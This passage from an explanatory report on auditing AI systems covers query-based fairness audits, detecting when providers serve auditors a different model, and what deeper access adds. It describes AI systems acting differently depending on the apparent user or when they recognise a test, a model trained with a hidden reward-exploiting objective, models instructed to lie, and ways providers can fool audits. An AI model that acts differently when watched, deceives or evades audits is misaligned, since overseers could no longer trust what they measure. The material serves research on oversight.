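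Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate rare failures with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method deliberately makes the model more harmful, then corrects for that. Because this requires altering the model's internal activations, an auditor with black-box access can't use it.

### Which inputs to sample

The size of the gap between two groups depends on which inputs the auditor averages over. Suppose a hiring tool favours one group by 10 points for warehouse jobs and treats the groups equally for office jobs. If 5% of each group's applications are for warehouse jobs, the overall gap is half a point. If half are, the gap is 5 points. An auditor who knows how the tool behaves, but not which jobs an employer's applicants apply for, cannot tell which figure describes that employer.

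Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with about 9,000 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. A clean result on those tests puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, unless the auditor can justify an assumption that connects the two. The test sets' designers meant them to resemble attacks, so the difference isn't necessarily a flaw, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

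### Choosing each query from earlier answers

An auditor can sometimes save many queries by using the answers so far to choose the next input. For example, a tool might accept everyone who scores above a secret cut-off between 0 and 100. The auditor tries 50, then 75 if the tool rejects that or 25 if it accepts, and so on. Seven queries are enough to find the cut-off to the nearest point. If the auditor knows how scores are distributed in each group, they can then calculate the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, which might have taken thousands of queries to estimate by random sampling.

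In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) turned this idea into a general method. The auditor starts with a family of models known to include the provider's, such as all models that add up weighted scores. After each answer, the auditor discards the models that would have answered differently and works out the largest and smallest gaps among those that remain. The auditor then chooses the next query to narrow this range as fast as possible in the worst case. Once the range is no wider than 2ε, its midpoint must be within ε of the true gap.

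Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for the same accuracy. For simple linear models with d features and well-behaved inputs, adaptive methods need on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries, which is far fewer when d is small and the auditor wants high precision. Finding the ideal next query is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang provide a more practical approximation.

Their method also offers some protection against cheating. After the audit, a provider might replace its model with one that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries but treats other people differently. If the new model belongs to the same family, its gap must still lie within the final range.

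Godinot and colleagues proved that, with this protection, adaptive querying does no better than random querying when the family is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, because the answer for one applicant then reveals nothing about the next. After testing 10% of each group, the auditor could narrow the gap only to a range 1.8 wide, out of a possible 2 (from −1 to 1). The result concerns providers who may switch models. Adaptive querying could still reduce the number of queries needed when the provider is honest and the model treats similar people similarly.

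Hartmann and colleagues found such savings with language models. They measured the gap between two groups in how well the audited model ranked the right cases above the wrong ones. Their method trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the inputs where the stand-ins disagree most.

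| Audited model | Target error | Adaptive queries | Random queries, balanced across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment classifier with a built-in bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same task | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving in queries came from a model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. With GPT-4.1-mini, the adaptive method did worse than random sampling for roughly the first hundred queries. The true gap for that model was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that when the stand-ins differ a lot from the audited model, the calculated interval is a practical guide without a guarantee. Saving queries also takes more computing time, because the stand-ins need retraining after every round.

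More recent work tries to reduce what each query reveals. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), each query combines one person from each protected group, and the auditor never sees the model's prediction for any individual. This makes it harder to use the audit to copy the model.

### What no number of queries shows

Even with unlimited queries, an auditor could learn only what a system does. The auditor could find that changing an applicant's name changes the answer, but not how the system came to treat names that way. One company might have trained its tool on biased past decisions without noticing the bias, while another asked its engineers to build it in. If the two tools gave the same answers for every possible applicant, the auditor could not tell from queries which company had intended the bias.

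The difference can matter in court because, as Cen and Alur note, much of American law considers intent when deciding who is culpable. An investigator would need documents, messages or testimony to establish intent, or to find out whether the company tested for bias before release or ignored an employee who warned about it.

Queries also give limited guidance on repairs. Bias caused by training data needs a different fix from bias caused by a bad cut-off, but the outputs may look the same. A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the tool wronged a particular applicant. Someone who wants a rejection overturned needs an examination of that decision, and perhaps of how the tool would have answered if a few details of the application had been different.

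## Whether the auditor reaches the model that users get

A large sample doesn't help an auditor who is testing the wrong system. The audit endpoint has to answer as the production model would, and an auditor who sees only outputs can't check this directly. The endpoint and the production model can differ by accident or because the provider wants to pass the audit. A regulator would treat those cases very differently, but either one makes the audit's conclusions about the model users get unreliable.

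### Accidental differences

Providers often change their models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 commercial endpoints, which were checked every hour for more than four months. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. The researchers inferred each change from a shift in output probabilities, so the evidence is indirect. When they asked two of the companies, neither denied making changes. Both said they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

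An audit that takes several weeks can cover two versions of a model, unless the provider agrees to keep one version fixed. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of whether Facebook's recommendations polarise users. The study drew criticism after it emerged that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

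Companies that host the same model also run it differently. They may store the weights at lower precision to save money, add a default system prompt, or change how randomly the model picks its words. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's released weights. Eleven endpoints gave measurably different answers, and some differed from the original more than a different model would have.

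Consumer products add routing and personalisation. If a product sends easy questions to a cheaper model, an auditor with a list of short test questions may mostly be testing that model. An auditor with a new account also misses any effects of a long conversation history. When a provider lifts its filters for testers, it deliberately gives them a different version from the one users get, which is not deceptive as long as the published results describe the version tested.

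### TikTok's research interface and Meta's Ad Library

Two well-documented mismatches come from social media companies' transparency tools. These tools return records rather than a model's answers, but they raise the same problem because the company under scrutiny supplies the evidence.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. Darius (2024), in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, describes using TikTok's research interface to collect posts by about 400 political parties around the 2024 European elections. Some of the numbers looked wrong, so the team compared them with TikTok's website and app. The research interface drastically under-reported video views and shares. It also merged comments and saves into one figure, and stopped collecting followers after about 3,000 accounts.

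TikTok had repaired the view and share counts by July 2024, after the elections. Darius thought the interface was probably reading from an outdated or incorrect database. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues cite the episode in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* as a sign that companies' manipulation of audits "is not theoretical", but it is better evidence of poor maintenance. It also shows how easily such an error goes unnoticed. The team discovered it only because someone checked the data by hand, and could measure it only by collecting the same figures from the public website.

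In June 2025, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues reported in *TikTok's Research API* that the interface had apparently not been fully functional for several months. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was breaching its duty to give researchers adequate access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into TikTok's compliance with Digital Services Act*.

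Meta deliberately changed what regulators found when they checked its advertisements, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal documents, also carried by Carrier Management (2025). The company runs a public, searchable library of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had learned that Japanese regulators were searching it to judge how well Meta dealt with scam advertisements. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months the searches turned up almost nothing, and a prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement. Meta then added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

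Meta's spokesperson replied that this wasn't misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about each individual search, since the regulators saw accurate results and might have found no discrepancy between the library and what users saw. But the regulators could no longer infer much about the rest of the platform from their searches, because Meta had removed the advertisements that their keywords would find. They could have avoided this only by searching for terms that Meta didn't expect.

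### Answers that depend on who is asking

A mismatch can also come from the model itself. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce published a study of how models respond to different users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Anthropic's Claude the same questions under 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, chosen with a focus on safety researchers
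- invented people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline

Claude received each identity as an email address and a short note on the user's background. This was realistic because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, passes the account's email address to the model. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. None of these tasks depended on who the user was.

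The average effects were small. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with the public, and its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower. Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points and it gave substantive help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often. It gave such help 13 points less often when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 showed lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was significant in 16.

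These figures probably overstate the effect on a typical audit. Zhong and colleagues ran a small pilot and scaled up only the tasks that showed an effect, while several more objective tasks showed none. Most of the tasks also measured what Claude predicted or judged, rather than how well it did important work. In a paired test like the hiring study, the auditor submits both applicants' profiles from the same account, so a shift that affects them equally cancels out. But an auditor who measures how often a model helps with dangerous requests has more reason to worry.

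Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable safeguard. In the main experiment, an automated judge found an explicit mention of the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. Models can also recognise a test from its content and change their behaviour.

Auditors can at least avoid using accounts that show their names and employers. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that human review of randomly sampled interactions would not reveal new problems before they happen, and said researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem.

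### Why more queries to the same endpoint don't help

Suppose a provider controls the audit endpoint, can tell which queries come from the auditor, and knows what the auditor is measuring. If some set of answers would pass the audit, the provider can return it, whatever its production model does. An honest provider with a fair model could have returned the same answers, so no statistical test can tell the two cases apart. Extra queries only give the auditor a more precise measurement of the endpoint. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relies on this endpoint alone cannot detect the manipulation.

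To give an auditor a different model from the one users get, a provider has to recognise the auditor. A dedicated audit endpoint makes that trivial. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out that regulators also usually announce their audits in advance. An auditor who buys ordinary API access without announcing it is harder to recognise, because the provider would have to pick the audit queries out of its normal traffic.

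To detect false answers without internal access, the auditor needs something that the provider doesn't control or doesn't know.

### Comparing the endpoint with a second source

The most direct check is to compare the audit endpoint's answers with answers collected through a channel that the provider cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the public product. If the two sources always match when the provider is honest, a single discrepancy reveals a problem.

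An audit endpoint and the public interface usually don't match perfectly. An audit endpoint for a hiring tool might have a field for the applicant's gender, while the public application form only takes a CV. The auditor would then have to guess gender from first names. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues used a rule based on the last letters of French first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. By their definition, even an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. With a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor could suspect manipulation only if there were more than about twelve.

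One test of the method used a simulated provider whose production model predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Women received a positive answer at 24% of the rate for men, below the simulation's legal threshold of 80%. The provider's audit endpoint changed some of the women's negative answers to positive, and once it changed about 32% of them, an auditor who saw only the endpoint would pass the system. With a total budget of 750 queries, 127 cross-checks gave a 70% chance of detecting manipulation at that level. About 340 cross-checks raised the chance to nearly 100%, but left fewer queries for measuring the gap between women and men.

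The provider must not be able to tailor the second source to the auditor. The auditor also has to estimate the matching error from independent data such as a census, because a provider that supplied the error rate could overstate it until its manipulation looked like ordinary noise. A rule for French names may also work badly elsewhere.

The main difficulty is getting access to the public side. Darius used software to copy figures from TikTok's website, but notes that this is getting harder and that X now requires a login to view posts. For a hiring tool, an auditor might have to submit invented applications to real employers. A chatbot is easier to reach, but its answers vary at random, so the auditor has to compare sets of answers rather than single ones.

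### Knowing some of the answers in advance

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what the answers should look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. A provider that alters its model's answers to close a gap between two groups will usually introduce errors, so the auditor measures the error rate as well as the gap, and suspects manipulation if the error rate is higher than a good model's should be.

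The correct answers must be hidden from the provider, which could otherwise choose answers that were both fair and accurate enough to pass. Even then, the method is weak when honest models make many mistakes, because altered answers can look like ordinary errors. In tests on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities, honest models were wrong about 10–20% of the time, and simulated providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

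Larger query budgets didn't reliably prevent concealment. The researchers tried 100 to 5,000 queries in four settings, and the amount a provider could conceal fell to zero in only one, an easy task in which the model judged whether a person was smiling. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because a provider can then remove the gap from its own answers without moving them away from the correct ones.

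Check queries are a more targeted version of the idea. The auditor mixes in some queries for which they already know the production model's answer, and detects manipulation if any of those comes back changed. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of success as

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

where n is the number of audit queries, m is the number of answers that the provider alters, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check query.

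Take an audit with 200 applicants from each of two groups, so that n = 400. Changing one answer moves one group's acceptance rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. A provider whose gap is one point over the limit therefore needs to change only two answers. If the provider cannot recognise any check queries (q = 1), the chances of catching it are:

| Answers altered | Gap concealed | 10 check queries | 50 check queries |
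|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 5 points | 22% | 72% |
| 20 | 10 points | 40% | 92% |
| 40 | 20 points | 65% | 99.5% |

Check queries are therefore good at catching a provider that hides a large violation but poor at catching one slightly over the limit. To have a 95% chance of catching a provider that altered two answers, the auditor would need to know roughly 311 of the 400 answers beforehand, leaving little to audit.

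An auditor could take those known answers from the provider's public API, which amounts to using a second source. The auditor could also pay people to label the cases, but their labels show what a good model would answer, so a mistake by an unmanipulated model could look like manipulation.

### Concealing which answers count

Meta could clean up the regulators' searches because it knew what they were. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider answers many queries without learning which ones the auditor will use:

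1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers. The requests are encrypted in such a way that the provider's computers can return the right answers without revealing which ones the auditor asked for.
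4. The auditor measures the gap on that subset, which can include check queries.

The researchers simulated providers that wanted to conceal half of their gap. The auditor had 50 check queries, and the provider had a 20% chance of recognising each one.

| Data and groups compared | Detection when the provider knows the audit set | Detection in an oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
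| COMPAS reoffending data, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles in the two harder cases, but this depends on how cautious the provider is. A provider that knows the audit set can alter just enough answers to get under the limit. In an oblivious audit, it has to allow for an unlucky sample. The simulated providers did this by removing their whole gap, so they altered twice the share of answers. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could have aimed exactly at the limit and altered no larger a share than one that knew the audit set. The mathematical guarantee has the same limitation, because it gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably but does not prove that a provider making fewer would fail.

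The results for hate speech were poor because the smaller language group made up only about 8% of the data, and a provider can shift a small group's rate by changing very few answers. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling the groups more evenly. The candidate set also has to resemble real users' inputs, because the provider knows which inputs are in the set and could behave well on only those.

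An oblivious audit requires more work from the provider than from the auditor. In the experiments, the provider had to answer twice as many queries as the auditor used. Retrieving each answer from a one-gibibyte database takes only about 0.12 seconds. The auditor learns no more about the model than from an ordinary audit of the same size.

Secure hardware can keep the questions secret even from the provider, so the provider can't tailor answers to them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an institute that works on verifying AI systems. A hardware check first let both parties approve the code that would run in a protected part of Google's computers. The encrypted questions and the model's weights were then combined there. But someone still has to establish that users get the same weights, and both sides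 have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Language models rarely give the same answer twice, so an auditor who compares two endpoints needs a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to both and measure how closely the answers match, character by character. If answers from the same endpoint resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other endpoint, the endpoints probably serve different versions of the model. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower precision or added watermarks. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

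The test is much less effective when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, when 20% of the answers came from a substitute model. The paper also reports large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so an auditor who treated every difference as cheating would accuse innocent providers.

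*API-TAIL* (October 2026) tries to allow for honest variation. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest settings, such as more randomness, tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method corrects for the shared shift and counts the remaining outliers.

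The researchers tested 26 honest endpoints, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where an older version of the same model supplied the substitute answers, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. Two earlier methods, including a version of Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test, never detected a 10% substitution once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation.

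*API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights. These were available for the open-weight models in the experiment, but an auditor of a closed model would need the provider's help. *KBF* (2026) does not need the weights. It asks for facts that a model barely knows and compares a suspect endpoint's answers with those of a trusted one. It caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled test, and found that 7 of 28 real resellers' endpoints were inconsistent with the models they advertised. However, the trusted endpoint must serve the genuine model. If the provider can tailor every channel available to the auditor, the method only shows that two of the provider's endpoints agree.

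According to the analysis in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), halving the share of substituted answers doubles the number of queries needed to detect substitution if the substitute is easy to tell apart from the advertised model, and quadruples it if not. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends making the auditor's prompts look like ordinary traffic so that the provider cannot single them out.

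Auditors can use similar tests to find out whether a model has changed since an audit. If the provider reveals output probabilities, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared with $146 for Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test. For auditors who see only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that looks for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output, then sends those inputs repeatedly. It matched the accuracy of methods that use probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. The researchers ran it on 131 endpoints.

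Such a monitor detects that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A provider might have moved to new hardware, or retrained the model in a way that doubled the gap between two groups of applicants. The auditor has to run the audit again to find out which.

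## What deeper access adds, and when more queries can replace it

An auditor who can look inside the model or read the provider's records can answer some of these questions in other ways. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need both kinds of access. Several of their arguments are strong, but different arguments support different kinds of access, and few audits need every kind.

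### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that query-based audits depend on guesses about which inputs matter, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model could receive. Standard test sets have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). An auditor with access to the model's internals can search more systematically, mainly by using gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. The auditor makes the change that moves the output furthest towards a failure, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

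This works best on images because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. For language models, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-only methods are competitive and that people can write very effective attacks by hand. Researchers also developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model, then trying the results on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite this to show that many black-box attacks rely on white-box access to another model. An auditor without internal access can therefore gain some of the same advantage, at least while open models resemble closed ones.

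Gradient searches find a different kind of failure. They tend to produce text that looks like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. An auditor with white-box access can also alter the activations directly, without looking for an input that would produce them. If the model still behaves safely, that is stronger evidence of safety than a set of safe answers, although the studies that Casper and colleagues cite for this mostly concern image systems.

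Queries are probably least adequate for finding dormant abilities. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check for this, but one who can only query it sees only the refusals. This check matters a lot if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone might steal the weights, and much less if neither is likely.

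Casper and colleagues also expect interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to support firmer conclusions. Their example is an audit of whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor with query access can compare the answers that conservative and liberal users get. Access to the chatbot's activations also lets the auditor train a small program to predict the user's politics from them. If no such program succeeds, the chatbot can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a chatbot that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry that information somewhere in its activations, whether or not it panders, so this test would rarely provide that reassurance.

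Casper and colleagues raise three other objections to query-based audits. A tool can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions through biased reasoning. Explanations of its decisions may be misleading, because changing one detail of an application at a time often fails to identify the real cause, and language models don't reliably describe their own reasoning. A developer who knows only which inputs failed can train the model on those inputs, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. Internal access should help with all three problems, but Casper and colleagues describe the available methods as imperfect and thorough analysis beyond simple tasks as an open challenge.

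Some of Casper and colleagues' best examples involve access to data and documents rather than to the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. An auditor can also learn from documents which tests the provider has already run, and whether the people who supplied its training data were a representative group. Google, by contrast, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

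Cen and Alur, whose paper came out a few months later, accept that deeper access can help, but they say that how much an auditor needs depends on the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is about a gap between two groups' acceptance rates, internal access can at most reduce the number of queries. If it is about the greatest harm that any input could cause, a gradient search could help a great deal. An auditor who wants to know whether a company trained its model on copyrighted books has to see the training data.

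In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) side with Casper and colleagues and compare most black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. The comparison doesn't fit tests like the paired-applicant study, which never asked the models whether they were fair. Tlaie and Farrell's own list of techniques fits Cen and Alur's view quite well, because the techniques require very different levels of access. Queries are enough for red teaming and for testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of data. Using gradients to look for a backdoor requires partial internal access, as does checking whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe.

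### When the provider chooses a convenient model

Some questions can't be answered from either queries or the weights. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that exploit model multiplicity to get the decisions they want. For example, a lender in a dispute with one applicant might want a model that rejects that applicant and is otherwise beyond reproach, and it could edit the weights of its existing model to get one. Chou and colleagues proved that if a model is flexible enough, such an edit can change one person's score and leave everyone else's in the data the same, except for people the model cannot tell apart from the target. On four datasets about credit, income and reoffending, they could reverse the decision for any single person they checked the model on, with one exception, while keeping the model's error within 1% of the original's.

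An auditor who only queried the edited model would get consistent answers and have no reason for suspicion. An auditor with the training code and data would discover the edit, because running the code produces the unedited model. But the lender could instead train many ordinary models with different settings and keep one that happens to reject the applicant. This gives the lender less control, but the code and data are genuine, and anyone who reruns them gets the same model. Chou and colleagues conclude that an auditor would catch this only if the lender had registered in advance how it would choose a model. They argued for their conclusions about auditors without testing any auditors, and assumed that companies avoid outright lies for fear of penalties.

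### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues compared levels of access more directly in an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The teams with the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, but the team with only API access did not. Goyal and colleagues cite this result as evidence that access matters.

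The game is suggestive evidence at best. Only one team worked without the weights and training data, so its failure could be due to skill or luck. The other teams received both, which makes it hard to tell which they needed. If the data would have been enough, the game supports giving auditors training data more than giving them the weights. The researchers had also planted the objective, so there was certain to be something to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to avoid false alarms as well as misses.

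### Trading access for queries and computing power

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published a more controlled comparison. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to give a verdict from whatever the auditor can see. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to separate real differences from chance.

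Combinations of resources that perform equally well show how much of one resource can replace another. If 1,000 queries without internal access work as well as 100 queries with access to one internal layer, an auditor who can't get that access can use 900 more queries instead.

The probe's first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions, from 4 to 100 queries. Full internal access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, except with the smallest probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points.

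Samples of 4 to 100 queries are very small for an audit. If an auditor simply compared 50 applicants from each group, and acceptance rates were near 50%, chance would typically put the estimated gap between the groups off by about 8 percentage points. With thousands of queries, the error would already be small, so internal access could do little to reduce it.

**False answers.** In the second task, a simulated provider sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

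Probes given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08, the last internal layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Probes with full access therefore averaged about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although that average includes probes with just one query per model.

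The auditor in this task had no second source and no answers known in advance, so the result applies only to auditors with nothing to compare the outputs with. It also depends on how carefully the provider cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose false answers that matched the honest ones in confidence. When they skipped that step, cheating could be detected almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A provider could also fake the internal layers, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a yes to a no.

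**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model's instructions told it either to be truthful or to deceive. In one example, Llama lied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional cuisine. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. Each such transcript came with a label, honest or lie, from which the probe could learn. With the largest probe, the average AUROC across the four models was:

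| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Access to one internal layer made most of the difference. With it, 100 transcripts were enough to score 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without it scored 0.90. Even that 0.90 required word probabilities, which count as grey-box access. With those probabilities, 1,000 transcripts did about as well as 3,000 without them.

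The averages hide large differences between models. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.93, the same as 100 with an internal layer, so matching the layer took about 30 times as many transcripts. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities matched about 180 with the layer. For Qwen, even 3,000, the largest number tested, scored only 0.88, well below the 0.98 from 100 with the layer. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access rule based on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

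The comparison probably understates what an auditor can learn from text. The probe received only a compressed count of the words and word fragments in each reply, without their order, and had no reference source for checking facts. An auditor who looked up Bishkek would catch that lie without any internal access. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds because other methods might do better with the same resources.

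The probes did much worse on lies that an auditor can't look up, such as a model's false claims about what it knows, although internal access should be more useful for these. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from to 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the new tests, where models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who said they wanted to cause harm, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Both had done better with word probabilities alone. More transcripts also made the probes with internal access slightly worse, on average, at detecting unfamiliar lies. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which was absent from some of the new tests, including the multiple-choice one.

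Deeper access still helped with some of the new lies. When Qwen falsely denied knowing an answer, the score rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with full access. But an auditor usually won't know in advance which kind of lie to expect, so a high score on a familiar kind is a weak reason to trust a lie detector in an audit.

The exact numbers from the first two tasks are unlikely to carry over to commercial systems, because the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs each and the data were simulated. Goyal and colleagues also tested no access deeper than activations. They left out fine-tuning, gradient searches, training data and documents, the kinds of access for which Casper and colleagues have their strongest arguments. The experiments are therefore good evidence against requiring the same internal access for every audit, but they don't show whether auditors need fine-tuning to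 test for dangerous abilities.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposals from January 2026 define levels that a law or contract could refer to. Charnock and colleagues have three access levels for tests of dangerous abilities, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to versions with and without safeguards and from different points in training, plus the model's written reasoning | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards; at least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
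| AL2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over random sampling, responses from the filters | Tool settings and the methods behind the provider's own tests | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full reports of internal tests; more than 20 working days | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

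AL1 counts as black-box access but goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues think it is the least that the European Union's code of practice allows for the most advanced models. Some outside evaluators have had less time than AL1 calls for, with less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide AL2 if trade secrets were suitably protected. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

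Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels cover the company as well as its models:

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks; queries to several versions, output scores, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
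| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
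| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

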